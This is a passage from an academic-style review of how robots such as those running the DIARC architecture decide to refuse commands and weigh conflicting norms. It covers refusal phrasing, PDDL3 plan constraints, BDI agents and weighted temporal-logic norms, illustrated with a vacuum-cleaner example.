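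In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams argue that a robot should cite moral grounds even when inability would be the more immediate reason to refuse. They write that appealing to morality, alongside inability or instead of it, lets the robot avoid implicitly condoning the request and draws attention to what is wrong with it. They also expect that as robots become more capable, fewer commands will be impossible for them and more will be impermissible. Their experiment did not test the argument about inability, because it compared polite and harsh objections to requests that the robot could carry out.

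The later cup experiment by Hanson and colleagues did test it. Ninety-seven people each chose their preferred refusal for three commands, which gave 291 choices. They chose a refusal that gave only the moral reason 132 times, one that gave both the moral reason and the robot's inability 126 times, one that gave only inability 13 times, and one that gave no reason 20 times. Participants had read that throwing was nearly impossible for the robot, but only 5 of the 97 chose inability alone for that command. One participant wrote that the robot's "ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor".

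This is good evidence against answering only "I cannot" when a request is clearly wrong. It is weaker evidence about minor norms, because participants on average rated even the command to push an empty cup onto somebody as somewhat wrong. They had also read about the robot's abilities beforehand, so they had less need to hear about them in the refusal. A person who did not know the robot's limits might wrongly infer from a purely moral refusal that it could do the task. Since people split almost evenly over whether to mention inability, the safest design has the robot work out both reasons before deciding what to say.

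A similar problem arises if the robot asks a question before it checks its norms. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, point out that DIARC used to ask for clarification as soon as it found a command ambiguous. Told to punch "the student" when there were two students, the robot would ask which one, as though it were willing to punch at least one of them. In their revised version, the robot makes a temporary copy of its knowledge of the world and simulates each possible meaning of the command there, looking for both forbidden and impossible steps. It then responds according to how many meanings survive:

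- If none do, it explains why it rejects each one.
- If one does, it says that it assumes the speaker meant that one, and begins.
- If several do, it asks the speaker to choose among those only.

Jackson and Williams tested the change by showing 80 people a video in which a man tells a Pepper robot to steal a cash box. One group saw the robot ask whether he meant the green box or the red one, and the other saw it refuse because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible, with a Bayes factor of about 19, meaning the data were about 19 times more likely if the predicted difference existed than if it did not. The refusal also changed what people thought the robot itself would consider permissible, and the evidence for this was far stronger, with a Bayes factor of almost 13,000. Both results come from a single scripted scene, but they indicate that the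 order of a robot's checks can affect what people believe about its norms, even if the robot would never have carried out the theft.

This robot's simulation checks for impermissible and infeasible steps together. DIARC's four checks could work similarly if the robot continued after the first failure and collected every reason. Some norms would be easy to check early. The knife rule, for example, names the action, so the robot can apply it without knowing how to perform that action. Other norms apply to the steps of a plan, so the robot cannot check them until it has one.

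Checking authority first can give the same wrong impression. If a stranger orders a robot to hit somebody and the robot replies only that the stranger is not authorized, the stranger may conclude that it would obey the same order from its owner.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different order, in which a machine checks whether a request is feasible, then safe, then consistent with norms, and finally efficient. The proposal has no implementation. Because feasibility comes first, this machine too could stop at "I cannot" without checking safety or norms. The paper separates safety from other norms partly because the two differ in who may overrule the machine. Users could override a refusal based on ethics or law if they understand the violation and accept liability for it. They could also override a refusal meant to protect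 themselves, but not one that protects other people nearby.

The 2022 rules contain no such override, so someone who wants Ravenna's mug has to get her permission. The knife rule also applies in the same way whoever is in front of the robot, although in the demonstration that person was the one who gave the command. Under the proposal by Slavkovik and colleagues, the person who gave the command could insist that the robot let go when standing there themselves, but not if a colleague were there instead.

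### When refusing would also break a norm

In the fourth check, the robot has to determine whether carrying out the commanded action would break a norm and whether leaving it undone would break one. Refusing is often harmless, as with the mug, but a robot that refuses to call an ambulance may do serious wrong. If neither acting nor refusing would break a norm, the robot can go ahead. Otherwise, Scheutz and colleagues write, it has to determine how the norms at stake "trade off" with its obligation to carry out the command, or with the failure to do so.

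The 2022 work on DIARC does not specify how the robot should balance its duty to obey against a duty to prevent harm. It gives no ranking or weights for norms, and none of the demonstrations includes a command that it would be wrong to refuse. The published rules about harm describe only the effects of actions that the robot performs. To recognise that withholding a painkiller leaves a patient in pain, the robot would need further rules about what happens when it does nothing.

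The order of the checks makes this harder. Suppose somebody is bleeding and an authorized person asks the robot for a first-aid kit that belongs to Ravenna. Ravenna has never given the robot permission to use the kit, so the precondition on "give" fails. Scheutz and colleagues place that kind of failure under authorization, the first check. The robot considers the effects of refusing only after a command has passed the other three checks, so it would refuse before it considered the injured person.

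Asking the question about refusing first would not be enough, because a precondition either holds or fails. The robot might recognise that it ought to help, but the failed precondition would still block the action. An engineer could write an emergency exception into the property rule, much as Briggs and Scheutz allowed for one in their rule about the table's edge. But the engineer would have to foresee each conflict between norms and decide in advance which norm should take priority.

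## Ruling out forbidden steps in a plan

The 2015 and 2022 rules test the goal a person states or the action the robot is about to take, so they can miss a forbidden step later in the plan. For example, "Report who is in this room" is a harmless request, but the robot should refuse if it would have to photograph a washroom to find out.

### Lists of forbidden actions and states

DIARC's simplest tool for catching forbidden steps is the goal manager's list of forbidden actions and states. According to the overview of DIARC by Scheutz and colleagues, the goal manager checks this list before it tests an action's preconditions. If the action is a script, the goal manager checks each of its steps in a similar way.

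If an engineer lists "take a photograph" as forbidden to protect people in washrooms, the robot will also refuse to photograph an empty corridor, because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the list takes no account of context. If the robot checks each step only when it reaches it, it could also call for everyone's attention in the washroom before finding that it is not allowed to take the picture.

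The test for forbidden states covers only direct effects. If nobody may unlock a patient's door, the goal manager can reject "unlock the door". But in a building where the fire alarm releases all the locks, it could still approve "test the fire alarm" unless somebody had recorded that effect. However, checking only direct effects avoids the open-ended proofs that concerned Scheutz and Malle in 2014.

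The list is part of an action-execution system that Scheutz, Malle and Briggs presented in *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (2015). They call it "a first attempt" and say it detects "(some)" norm violations. Like the 2014 design, it consults an ethical reasoner in dilemmas and keeps a trace, which here includes any states that might have violated norms. The robot needs this record to justify its choice, because any choice in a dilemma breaks a norm and people blame those who break norms.

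A separate reasoner still depends on the rest of the robot. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that this is true even of a perfect ethical reasoner, because the robot has to turn what it perceives into the morally relevant facts that the reasoner works from, and mistakes at that stage can lead to unethical behaviour. For example, a reasoner that weighs pain correctly won't help a patient if the robot mistakes the patient's groan for a yawn.

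The Tufts group has also proposed a check that uses remembered situations instead of a list. Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, have the robot compare what it is about to do with stored scenarios, some acceptable and some not. In their example, a robot is about to carry a knife to somebody in a kitchen without warning her. The software scores the resemblance to three scenarios:

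- An attacker surprises somebody from behind with a baseball bat (0.4465).
- Somebody surprises another person with a bouquet of flowers (0.4285).
- Somebody carrying a hot saucepan warns the people nearby while passing behind them (0.2910).

The closest match is an attack, so the robot changes its script to alert the person first. The saucepan scenario then becomes the closest match, and the robot goes ahead. This method can repair a script instead of only blocking it. But the robot considers only whether the closest match is acceptable, so if the flowers scenario had scored just 0.02 higher, the robot would have walked up with the knife unannounced. Sarathy and colleagues offer the example as a proof of concept and list computational complexity among the problems still to solve.

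### Norms as constraints on a whole plan

The list ignored context and didn't look ahead, and Jackson and colleagues dealt with both weaknesses by connecting the goal manager to a planner. They write a norm as C ⟹ op(x). In a ban on taking pictures in the washroom, the context C is being in the washroom and the forbidden action x is taking a picture. Human operators write the norms in advance, but other DIARC components can also add them through the planner's interface.

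The planner takes problems written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard notation with two parts. The domain description lists the kinds of fact that can be true, such as "the robot is in place p", and the available actions with their preconditions and effects. The fact description lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. Jackson and colleagues use PDDL3 because this version can also express conditions that must hold throughout a plan, and they write each norm as such a condition.

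The goal manager assembles most of the problem automatically:

1. It collects the actions that the robot's components offer. If the component that controls an arm stops running, the planner loses the arm's actions.
2. It gives every action an extra effect recording that the robot has done it. "Grasp x" produces the fact "did grasp x", as well as any other effects an engineer has listed, such as "holding x".
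3. Just before each planning request, it asks other components which objects and properties they currently know about.
4. It adds the robot's present location, such as "in corridor", to the starting facts. The location comes from software that recognises places in laser scans, so a wrong label would bring the wrong norms into play.
5. It sends the goal and waits for the planner to finish.

The planner turns all of this into one large true-or-false formula and passes it to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. In a typical encoding, the formula has a variable for every fact and action at every step, such as "the robot is in the washroom at step 2" and "the robot takes a picture at step 2". Its clauses require that the starting facts hold at step 0, that the goal holds at the end, that an action happens only if its preconditions hold, and that a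 fact stays the same unless an action changes it. If the solver finds values that satisfy every clause, the actions marked true, in order, are the plan.

A norm adds a clause for every step. The washroom norm becomes "at step 1, not both in the washroom and taking a picture", with the same clause repeated for each later step. A plan that breaks the norm does not satisfy the formula, so the solver cannot return it. If a permissible detour exists, the solver can find it in the same search.

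This guarantee covers only facts that reach the planner. Jackson and colleagues send it the robot's location but not everything the robot knows about every object, because processing mostly irrelevant details would waste computation. They built a way to request facts about particular objects but left its use during planning for later. By convention, PDDL treats any fact missing from the starting list as false. A norm against using other people's mugs would therefore have no effect if the planner never received the fact that the mug is Anna's, even if the robot had stored it elsewhere.

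### The unsatisfiable core

When no plan satisfies the formula, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of clauses that cannot all be true together but could be if any one were removed. The core can contain goals, preconditions, actions and norms. If it contains a norm and some actions, the norm rules those actions out. If it contains no norm, the robot has no means of reaching the goal. The dialogue software could use the core to explain a refusal, but Jackson and colleagues left turning it into speech for future work.

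Minimality has a drawback that they do not discuss. If a command is both impossible and forbidden, either reason is enough to rule out every plan, so the core may contain only one of them. When Alice asks Pepper to fetch Bob's backpack, the core might include the robot's weak arms but not the norm against taking other people's things. Hanson and colleagues warned against that answer. The planner could find both reasons by running twice, once without the norms and once on the assumption that the robot is strong enough.

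### The washroom test

Jackson and colleagues tried the system on one scenario, set in a university building. The robot was a Husky, a wheeled machine with no arms. It had four places to recognise: a corridor, a lab, a washroom and a study room. In each one a person gives the command "report occupants". Three actions are relevant:

- **Report occupants** achieves the goal but requires a picture of the room.
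- **Take picture** requires that the robot has first made a noise to get people's attention.
- **Make a noise** has no requirements.

The single norm forbids taking a picture in the washroom. In the corridor, lab and study room, the planner returned the same plan, which was to make a noise, take a picture and report. In the washroom, it returned an unsatisfiable core showing that taking a picture is incompatible with being there. The 2015 rules would probably have allowed the command in all four places, because a report on occupants does not suggest danger.

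The robot did not carry out any of these plans. To avoid gathering students during the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers recorded the laser scans beforehand and played them back. They also had not yet built the software that would convert a plan into a script DIARC can run. They tested only the steps that turn sensor data into a place label and then use that label to produce a plan or a refusal, and these worked in all four cases.

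The scenario was too small to show the planner's main advantage over a list, the ability to search for another route. The three actions form a single chain, so the planner could only accept or reject it. The washroom result also suggests that the planner had no action for moving the robot. As printed, the fact "did take picture" does not record which room the picture shows, so a planner that could move the robot might have sent it out to photograph the corridor and then treated the occupants as reported.

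According to Tufts HRI Lab's documentation, *Class GoalManagerImpl*, DIARC's goal manager verifies that all goals and actions are acceptable, reads PDDL files, and can plan when connected to a planner. The documentation does not explain how norms would affect such a plan.

### Working through the encoding

Jackson and colleagues do not discuss the problems that follow. They emerge when we apply the published formulas to cases outside the test.

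The norm in the washroom test reads, in PDDL3, "always: not did take picture, or not in washroom". PDDL3's conditions describe states and not actions, which is presumably why the norm refers to the fact "did take picture" and not to the action itself. In PDDL a fact remains true until some action makes it false, and Jackson and colleagues mention no action that resets a "did" fact. If nothing resets it, a robot that photographs the corridor and then goes to clean the washroom breaks the constraint on arrival:

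| Step | What has just happened | Did take picture | In washroom | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot starts in the corridor | False | False | Holds |
| 1 | It photographs the corridor | True | False | Holds |
| 2 | It enters the washroom | True | True | Broken |

The planner would reject the plan even though the robot takes no picture in the washroom, but it would accept the two jobs in the opposite order. The constraint as printed therefore means "do not be in the washroom after taking a picture anywhere". The washroom test could not have revealed this, because each command involved only one place. The goal manager also sends new starting facts with every request, which may clear the "did" facts between commands. If so, the problem would arise only within a single plan.

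Making each "did" fact expire after one step would fix this case but could break others. The robot must have taken a picture before it can report, and this condition would fail if it did anything else in between. It would be better to record the place with the action, so that the norm forbids "did take picture in washroom". The problem comes from the PDDL version. The general formula for prohibitions works if x stands for the action at that step, since the solver can have a separate variable for that action.

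Obligations are harder to handle because the formula rules out any step at which the context holds and the obligatory thing does not. This works for a duty that applies continuously, such as keeping a door closed during an operation, but not for one with a deadline, such as "water the plants by noon". If the context is "before noon" and the obligation is "the plants are watered", the plants must already be watered at the first step. If they are dry at the start, every plan breaks the norm, including a plan to water them.

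An engineer could instead require that the plants have already been watered at every step after noon. The planner would need to keep track of time, and the rule would have no effect on a plan that finished at eleven. If the robot missed the deadline, every later plan would begin in violation, so the planner could not even produce a plan to water the plants late. PDDL3's operators for "at some point" and "within a given time" express such duties better, but Jackson and colleagues' translation does not use them.

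The same problem can arise when the robot has done nothing wrong. Suppose a norm forbids the robot from being in the washroom while somebody is using it, and a person walks in while the robot is cleaning there. If the starting moment counts as a step, as it does in standard PDDL3, every plan violates the norm from the start, and the solver will find no plan for leaving. The planner would have to apply the norm from a later step to give the robot time to leave.

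Steps that are permissible on their own can also be wrong in combination. For example, three doses of a painkiller may each be permissible while all three together are not. A constraint on single steps catches this only if an engineer adds a fact that counts the doses. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) addresses the more general question of how to judge a whole plan. It extends ethical principles traditionally used to judge single actions so that they cover sequences of actions.

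### Agents that choose among ready-made plans

Earlier work on software agents dealt with some of these problems. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores beliefs about the world, objectives it might pursue (desires) and courses of action it has committed to (intentions). It usually takes its plans from a library that a programmer wrote in advance. The programmer cannot foresee every norm the agent will meet, so researchers looked for ways to adapt existing plans to new norms. In *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of an agent whose plan for building a refugee camp assumes plentiful fuel. If fuel becomes scarce, banning long drives after the camp is built may let the agent keep using the plan.

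An earlier system, Normative AgentSpeak(L), suppressed any plan in the library that violated a prohibition. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues write in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* that its norms were too coarse, since each could refer only to very specific instances of a plan or to all of them. In their design, ν-BDI, every norm has a condition that switches it on, another that switches it off and, where needed, limits on the values it covers, so one norm can forbid movement into a range of areas.

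A norm in ν-BDI can concern either an action or a state. Meneguzzi and colleagues justify having both with an example from drug law. No law forbids being under the influence of opiates, but it matters whether the person took heroin or prescribed morphine. Similarly, if the washroom norm banned the action "take picture", the robot could still record a video, whereas a ban on the state "has an image of the washroom" would cover both.

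Their main example is an agent that helps emergency workers during a flood. Its plan is to isolate the flooded area, evacuate the people in it to another area, and send in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people into an area that is currently unsafe. Another requires that the services come from nearby, which for a flood in area 1 means areas 2 to 4. The agent has six ways to fill in the plan:

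| People go to | Services come from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to send help from nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Broken | Met |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Broken | Met |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Broken | Not met |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Kept | Met |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Kept | Not met |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Kept | Not met |

Area 2 becomes unsafe only when the agent isolates area 1, so the ban on evacuating people there takes effect after the plan's first step. An agent that checked only the norms in force when it chose a plan would miss this ban. ν-BDI simulates each option to the end, updates the active norms after every action, and picks the option that sends people to area 3 and services from area 4. The washroom test did not include this kind of case, in which the robot's own actions change which norms apply.

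ν-BDI also avoids the trap of starting in violation. It does not expect an agent to satisfy a norm in the very state that activates it, because the agent may not control the circumstances that did so. Its obligations work differently too. The agent fulfils one by doing the required thing once before the obligation expires, which fits "by noon". Meneguzzi and colleagues leave for later the obligations that must hold continuously, the only kind that Jackson and colleagues' formula expresses.

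Using a ready-made plan takes less computation than searching for a new one, but the agent cannot find a permissible plan that nobody has written into the library. Meneguzzi and colleagues also assume that every action succeeds, which is a larger simplification for a robot that can drop things than for a program that advises people. They tested ν-BDI on a hypothetical emergency evacuation and concluded that the computation needed to reason about norms stayed within reasonable bounds. By default, ν-BDI ranks plans by score without excluding those that break a norm, though a designer can set it to reject every such plan.

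van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, express norms in temporal logic, which can state the order of events. A rescue robot might have to send its team a message before it leaves a room. At each step their agent takes an action that it would have chosen anyway, provided the norms allow it. If they allow none of those, it may take any other action that complies. The framework distinguishes weak compliance, in which an agent may abort to avoid a violation, from strong compliance, in which it goes on acting indefinitely without one. The results are proofs and not experiments. They show that no agent can comply strongly with every possible set of norms, since some sets are inconsistent, and they identify sets of norms for which strong compliance is certain.

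Oren and colleagues ran a simulation in which an agent clears bombs from a grid under ten rules that switch norms on and off. Their norms restrict how the agent performs an action, for instance by forbidding it to set off an explosion within one square of itself. Permissions serve as exceptions to other norms. If an obligation limits some distance to under 30 and a permission allows anything under 40, the agent may use 35 without a violation. In Jackson and colleagues' planner, a permission adds no constraint, so an engineer would have to write such an exception into the context of the obligation.

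The simulation compared an agent that always obeyed its norms with one that could break a minor norm to satisfy a more important one. Their behaviour differed only in rare positions. When dangerous bombs surrounded it, the obedient agent never moved, because every move led onto a forbidden square. The other agent stepped onto one of those squares and, from two squares away, blew up the bomb on the opposite side, so it could carry on. Over randomly generated grids, the second agent did only slightly better. Both took about 13 seconds to choose each action on a 2.4 GHz computer, because the program evaluated every possible way of carrying out the plan.

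## Weighing norms when they cannot all be obeyed

When no plan satisfies every norm, the planner that Jackson and colleagues use returns no plan. The 2022 version of DIARC does not settle how to weigh a duty to obey against a duty to prevent harm, and the group's earlier designs pass such cases to an ethical reasoner. A robot that must act anyway needs a way to choose which norm to break. DIARC's existing method for ranking goals was built for a different problem.

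### Goals that compete for the robot's body

Two goals compete when they need the same part of the robot at the same time, for example when one script calls for driving left and another for driving right. DIARC therefore gives every goal a priority. *Novel Mechanisms for Natural Human-Robot Interactions in the DIARC Architecture*, by Scheutz, Briggs and colleagues, describes how DIARC computes this priority from the goal's urgency, the expected utilities and the robot's overall affective state. DIARC derives the affective state from how each software component is operating.

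If two scripts conflict, the one serving the higher-priority goal controls the resource, as Schermerhorn and Scheutz explain in *Using Logic to Handle Conflicts between System, Component, and Infrastructure Goals*. According to the Tufts HRI Lab's documentation, a component can also submit a goal with an explicit priority number and tier, and the goal manager can suspend a goal and resume it later.

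Some conflicts are hard to notice. Schermerhorn and Scheutz describe a patrol robot that sounds a siren when it detects an intruder. A remote operator then tells it to listen for which way the intruder fled. The robot can't hear anything over its own siren, and the operator, who receives only the robot's speech, doesn't know the siren is on. If the software records that the siren needs the speakers on and listening needs them off, the robot can detect the contradiction and let the operator choose.

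They also distinguish hard goals, which the robot must achieve, from soft goals, which it pursues only if it can do so without violating a hard one. In their trial, an operator tells a search robot to go to the end of a dark hallway, keep its lights off at all times, and try to report any wounded people. The first two are hard goals and the last is soft. The experimenter then sabotages the infrared camera, and the robot switches to an ordinary camera, which needs light. The vision software requests light when its images are too dark, which contradicts the operator's order to keep the lights off.

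DIARC stores "keep the lights off" as a goal, but it is a prohibition, and priorities are a poor way to handle prohibitions. When a goal is outranked, the robot can often pursue it later, but when a norm is outranked, the robot breaks it. Urgency and affective state also should not affect a norm's priority. A norm against injuring people should not carry less weight because the robot is short of time or one of its components is working badly.

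### How one conflict can make everything obligatory

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, define a norm conflict as follows:

Conflict(φ, ψ) ↔ O(φ) ∧ O(ψ) ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

The symbol ◇ means "it is possible that", so φ and ψ conflict if the robot is obliged to bring about each of them but cannot bring about both. The care robot that Scheutz and Malle describe faces such a conflict when its patient needs a painkiller and the supervisor is out of reach, because it is obliged both to give the drug and not to give it.

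In standard deontic logic, a conflict like this has an absurd consequence, which Kasenberg and Scheutz call normative explosion: everything becomes obligatory. They do not spell out the derivation, but it takes only two ordinary principles. One is that if the robot is obliged to do A and obliged to do B, it is obliged to do both. The other is that if it is obliged to do A, and A implies B, it is obliged to do B. (A robot obliged to close every window is obliged to close the kitchen window.) For the care robot, the argument runs:

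1. The robot is obliged to give the drug, and it is obliged not to give the drug.
2. By the first principle, it is obliged to give the drug and not give it.
3. "The robot gives the drug and does not give it" is a contradiction, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, including "the robot floods the kitchen".
4. By the second principle, the robot is obliged to flood the kitchen.

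The same argument works with anything else in place of "floods the kitchen". Logicians can block it by giving up one of the principles, but Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that every such repair weakens something that had seemed self-evident. Without the first principle, for instance, a robot with a duty to lock the door and a duty to switch off the oven could not conclude that it has to do both.

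Explosion is a problem only for a robot that reasons with the full logic. DIARC's 2015 rules contain neither principle, so they can hold conflicting statements about the same goal without explosion. In the planner, a conflict causes the opposite problem by leaving the robot with no acceptable plan. But every robot with more than a few norms needs some way to settle conflicts, and this is the 2018 paper's main contribution.

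Kasenberg and Scheutz first rank norms by strength. If φ and ψ conflict and the obligation to achieve ψ is stronger, the robot has permission not to achieve φ. A ranking can't resolve a conflict between two norms that are equally strong or that nobody has compared, so they add numerical weights, and the robot keeps the set of compatible norms with the largest total weight. Their working system uses only the weights. It calculates the best the robot can do in its situation, rather than deriving what the robot ought to do from general principles of obligation.

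### Norms as formulas about time

Each norm in this system is a weight together with a formula in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of moments. The formulas use four operators besides the usual "and", "or" and "not":

- **X φ**: φ holds at the next step.
- **F φ**: φ holds at some future step.
- **G φ**: φ holds at every step.
- **φ U ψ**: φ holds until ψ does.

The example throughout is a robot vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person. It has up to four norms:

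| Norm | Formula, simplified | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Do not get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | G ¬injured(person) | 40,000 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | G (¬robotTalks U ¬personTalking) | 5 |

Temporal logic can express duties that the planner's formula for obligations could not. For example, if "noon" stands for noon or any later time that day, "water the plants by noon" becomes ¬noon U watered, meaning "it is not yet noon until the plants are watered".

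Software then turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state at each step according to which statements are true. The automaton for the watering norm needs three states: still waiting, watered in time, and too late. The current state is all the robot needs to store about the past to apply that norm. These machines are deterministic Rabin automata, which can also handle norms about an endless future, such as "recharge again and again, forever". Whether an infinite run satisfies such a norm depends on which states the automaton visits infinitely often and which it eventually leaves for good.

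### The world as a set of chances

The planner in the previous section assumed that each action has a known result. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead describe the world as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. In their vacuum world, the person moves to the other room with probability 0.125 at each step and usually makes a new mess with probability 0.2. Each state is labelled with the statements that are true in it, such as "all the rooms are clean". A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the robot's task is to find a good one.

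The system combines its model of the world with the automata, so a single state might record that the robot is in Room 1 with four units of battery, the person is in Room 2, and the watering norm is still pending. Earlier work by Ding and colleagues showed how to search such a model for the policy most likely to satisfy a temporal formula. When the norms conflict, however, every policy has zero probability of satisfying all of them, so the method rates a robot that tries to obey as many as it can no higher than one that does nothing.

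### Suspending a norm at a cost

When the robot cannot obey every norm, it can suspend some of them. At each step, it chooses an ordinary action, such as moving east, and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton stays in its current state for that step, and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight.

This mechanism would fix two faults of the planner, which could not plan to water the plants late or to leave a washroom that somebody had just entered. The robot could suspend the watering norm until it had watered the plants, but it would incur a penalty for each step of delay, so it would have a reason to hurry. It could also suspend the washroom norm for as long as it takes to leave.

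The system adds up the costs over an endless future, but it multiplies a cost t steps from now by γ^t. The number γ (gamma), called the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Without it, many of the totals would be infinite and the robot could not compare them. With γ = 0.99, the value used in all the tests, a violation at the next step counts for 99% of one now, and a violation 69 steps away counts for about half. If the robot suspends a norm of weight w forever, the total is

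w + wγ + wγ² + … = w / (1 − γ)

or 100 times the weight when γ is 0.99.

To choose a policy, the software first finds the regions of the combined model in which the robot could stay forever while meeting the automata's conditions. It then uses value iteration, which starts with a rough estimate of the future penalty from each state and repeatedly corrects it using the estimates for the states that might come next. This identifies the actions in each state that lead to the lowest expected penalty. Where several actions are equally good, another program can choose among them to pursue the robot's other goals, so the norms take priority over those goals. This partly answers Scheutz's worry about adding moral penalties to factors such as energy use, since energy affects the vacuum robot's choice only when running out would break a norm.

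The behaviour with the lowest penalty in a region might never return to a state that some norm requires the robot to keep visiting. Kasenberg and Scheutz first propose that the robot occasionally take a random action from among those that keep it in the region. Few people would want a robot carrying medicine to act randomly, but in every case Kasenberg and Scheutz tried, they could avoid this by narrowing the permitted actions further.

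The software does most of this work once, before the robot acts. At each later step, the robot uses what has happened since to reconsider which norms to count as suspended during earlier steps. If the person does something improbable, the robot looks at the interpretations of its history that still leave it able to satisfy its norms, and continues from the one with the least serious suspensions.

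### What the vacuum robot does

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the system in four simulated scenarios that introduce the norms one at a time. The first involves only the cleaning norm, but the robot still cannot fully obey it, because the person keeps making messes, vacuuming drains the battery, and a robot with a flat battery can never clean again. The robot vacuums for as long as it can and then docks to recharge, since suspending the norm temporarily is a smaller violation than suspending it permanently.

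A puddle on the floor of Room 1 is harmless to people and will evaporate in three steps, but vacuuming it will damage the robot, so the norm against damage now applies too. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97, and vacuuming carries a penalty of 200. The robot therefore waits, and if the person makes a mess in Room 2 in the meantime, it goes there to clean that up.

Now suppose there is broken glass in Room 1. It won't disappear by itself, it will damage the robot, and it injures the person every time they walk in. The robot has no way to warn anyone. Leaving the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least 5,001, made up of 1 for the dirty floor and 40,000 × 0.125 for the chance of an injury. The penalty for vacuuming is only 200, so the robot vacuums up the glass even though this damages it.

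**The phone call.** The glass is there again, but the robot can go to Room 2 and warn the person, who will then step around it safely. The person may be on the phone, so the norm against interrupting comes into play. It takes one step to reach them, and they will still be talking with probability 0.8. If the robot gives the warning and then leaves the glass where it is forever, the expected cost is

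5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

This is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

In this scenario the robot interrupts the call even though the person does not change rooms while on the phone. Kasenberg and Scheutz do not explain why. It probably does so because, if it waited, the person could hang up and walk into Room 1 before it finished its warning. If the person is as likely to move as before, that risk would carry a penalty of 5,000, compared with 5 for an interruption.

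The first three decisions seem sensible. The last is more debatable, because many people would rather scratch the robot's brush than leave glass on the floor permanently, and a visitor who missed the warning could still get hurt. The model includes only one person and assumes that one warning removes the danger. Kasenberg and Scheutz present the scenarios as a proof of concept and did not ask people if they agreed with the robot's choices.

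### How much depends on the numbers

The figure of 103.96 consists almost entirely of the cost of leaving the floor dirty forever, and that cost depends on the discount factor. If we raise γ from 0.99 to 0.995, the calculation becomes

5 × 0.995 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.995) = 3.98 + 200 = 203.98

Vacuuming still carries a penalty of 200, so the robot would now leave the person to their call and vacuum up the glass. The choice switches at a discount factor of about 0.9949. The norms have not changed, and nobody has a strong opinion about whether a violation should lose 1% or 0.5% of its importance per step. Doubling the weight of the cleaning norm would have the same effect, since the penalty for leaving the glass would then be 200 even before adding the penalty for the interruption.

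The length of a time step also affects the decision. Suppose an engineer halves the step and adjusts γ so that penalties are discounted at the same rate per minute as before. The robot is then penalized for the dirty floor twice as often, and the total penalty for warning and leaving rises to about 203. If damage from the glass still counts as one violation, the robot will vacuum. To preserve the original decision, the engineer would have to halve the weight of the cleaning norm, which applies for as long as the floor is dirty, but not the weight of damage, which happens once.

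The cost of vacuuming also depends on what counts as a single violation. The cost is 200 if "robotDamaged" is true only at the moment the damage occurs. But the vacuum robot's health never recovers, so an engineer might reasonably let the label stay true afterwards. The robot would then violate the norm as written, "always not damaged", at every later step, raising the cost to 200 / (1 − 0.99), or 20,000.

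The other two choices are much more stable. For the puddle, the total penalties are about 3 and 200 whichever discount factor we use. For the glass, one step of delay would carry a larger penalty than vacuuming even if the person entered the room 25 times less often than the model assumes. The method is therefore dependable when one norm clearly matters more, but small changes in the numbers can change its choice when the totals are close. An engineer could test for this by recalculating with slightly different numbers, and the robot could ask a person whenever its choice changed.

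### Where the weights come from

An engineer has to choose the weights by hand, and they imply trade-offs that few people would state openly. In the vacuum world, one injury to a person counts as much as 200 instances of damage to the robot or 8,000 interruptions. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that someone must specify both the formulas and the weights in advance. They suggest combining the system with methods for learning norms from instruction or observation, and mention other ways of recording preferences, including a strict ranking (lexicographic ordering).

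A strict ranking handles small risks badly, although it avoids exchange rates because no number of interruptions could outweigh an injury. If preventing injuries always came first, the robot would have to interrupt a phone call whenever doing so had the slightest chance of preventing an injury. With the published weights, it interrupts only to remove a risk of injury greater than 1 in 8,000, and it accepts damage to itself only to remove a risk greater than 1 in 200. We may disagree with those thresholds, but a robot that acts under uncertainty needs some threshold.

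Weights also let the decision depend on how long a violation lasts. Suppose an engineer gives the care robot's norm against unapproved medication a weight of 50 and its norm against leaving the patient in pain a weight of 1 per minute, with γ at 0.99 per minute. If the connection were known to be down for ten minutes, the discounted penalty for waiting would be about 10, so the robot would wait. If the outage were known to last more than 69 minutes, the penalty would exceed 50, and the robot would give the drug at once. Ranking the two norms would produce the same decision whether the outage lasted a minute or a day.

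These invented weights also show how badly the method can go wrong. Because of the discounting, the total penalty for untreated pain can never exceed 100, however long the pain lasts. If the engineer had assigned a weight of 101 to unapproved medication, the robot would let the patient suffer indefinitely.

### Discounting future wrongs

By the same arithmetic, with γ at 0.99, an injury to a person about 530 steps from now counts for less than damage to the robot now. If each step lasted one second, the robot would sacrifice a person's safety nine minutes from now to protect itself. Two reasons economists sometimes discount future costs, that money can earn interest and that the future is uncertain, do not apply here. An injury does not become less serious because it happens later, and the Markov decision process already includes the uncertainty.

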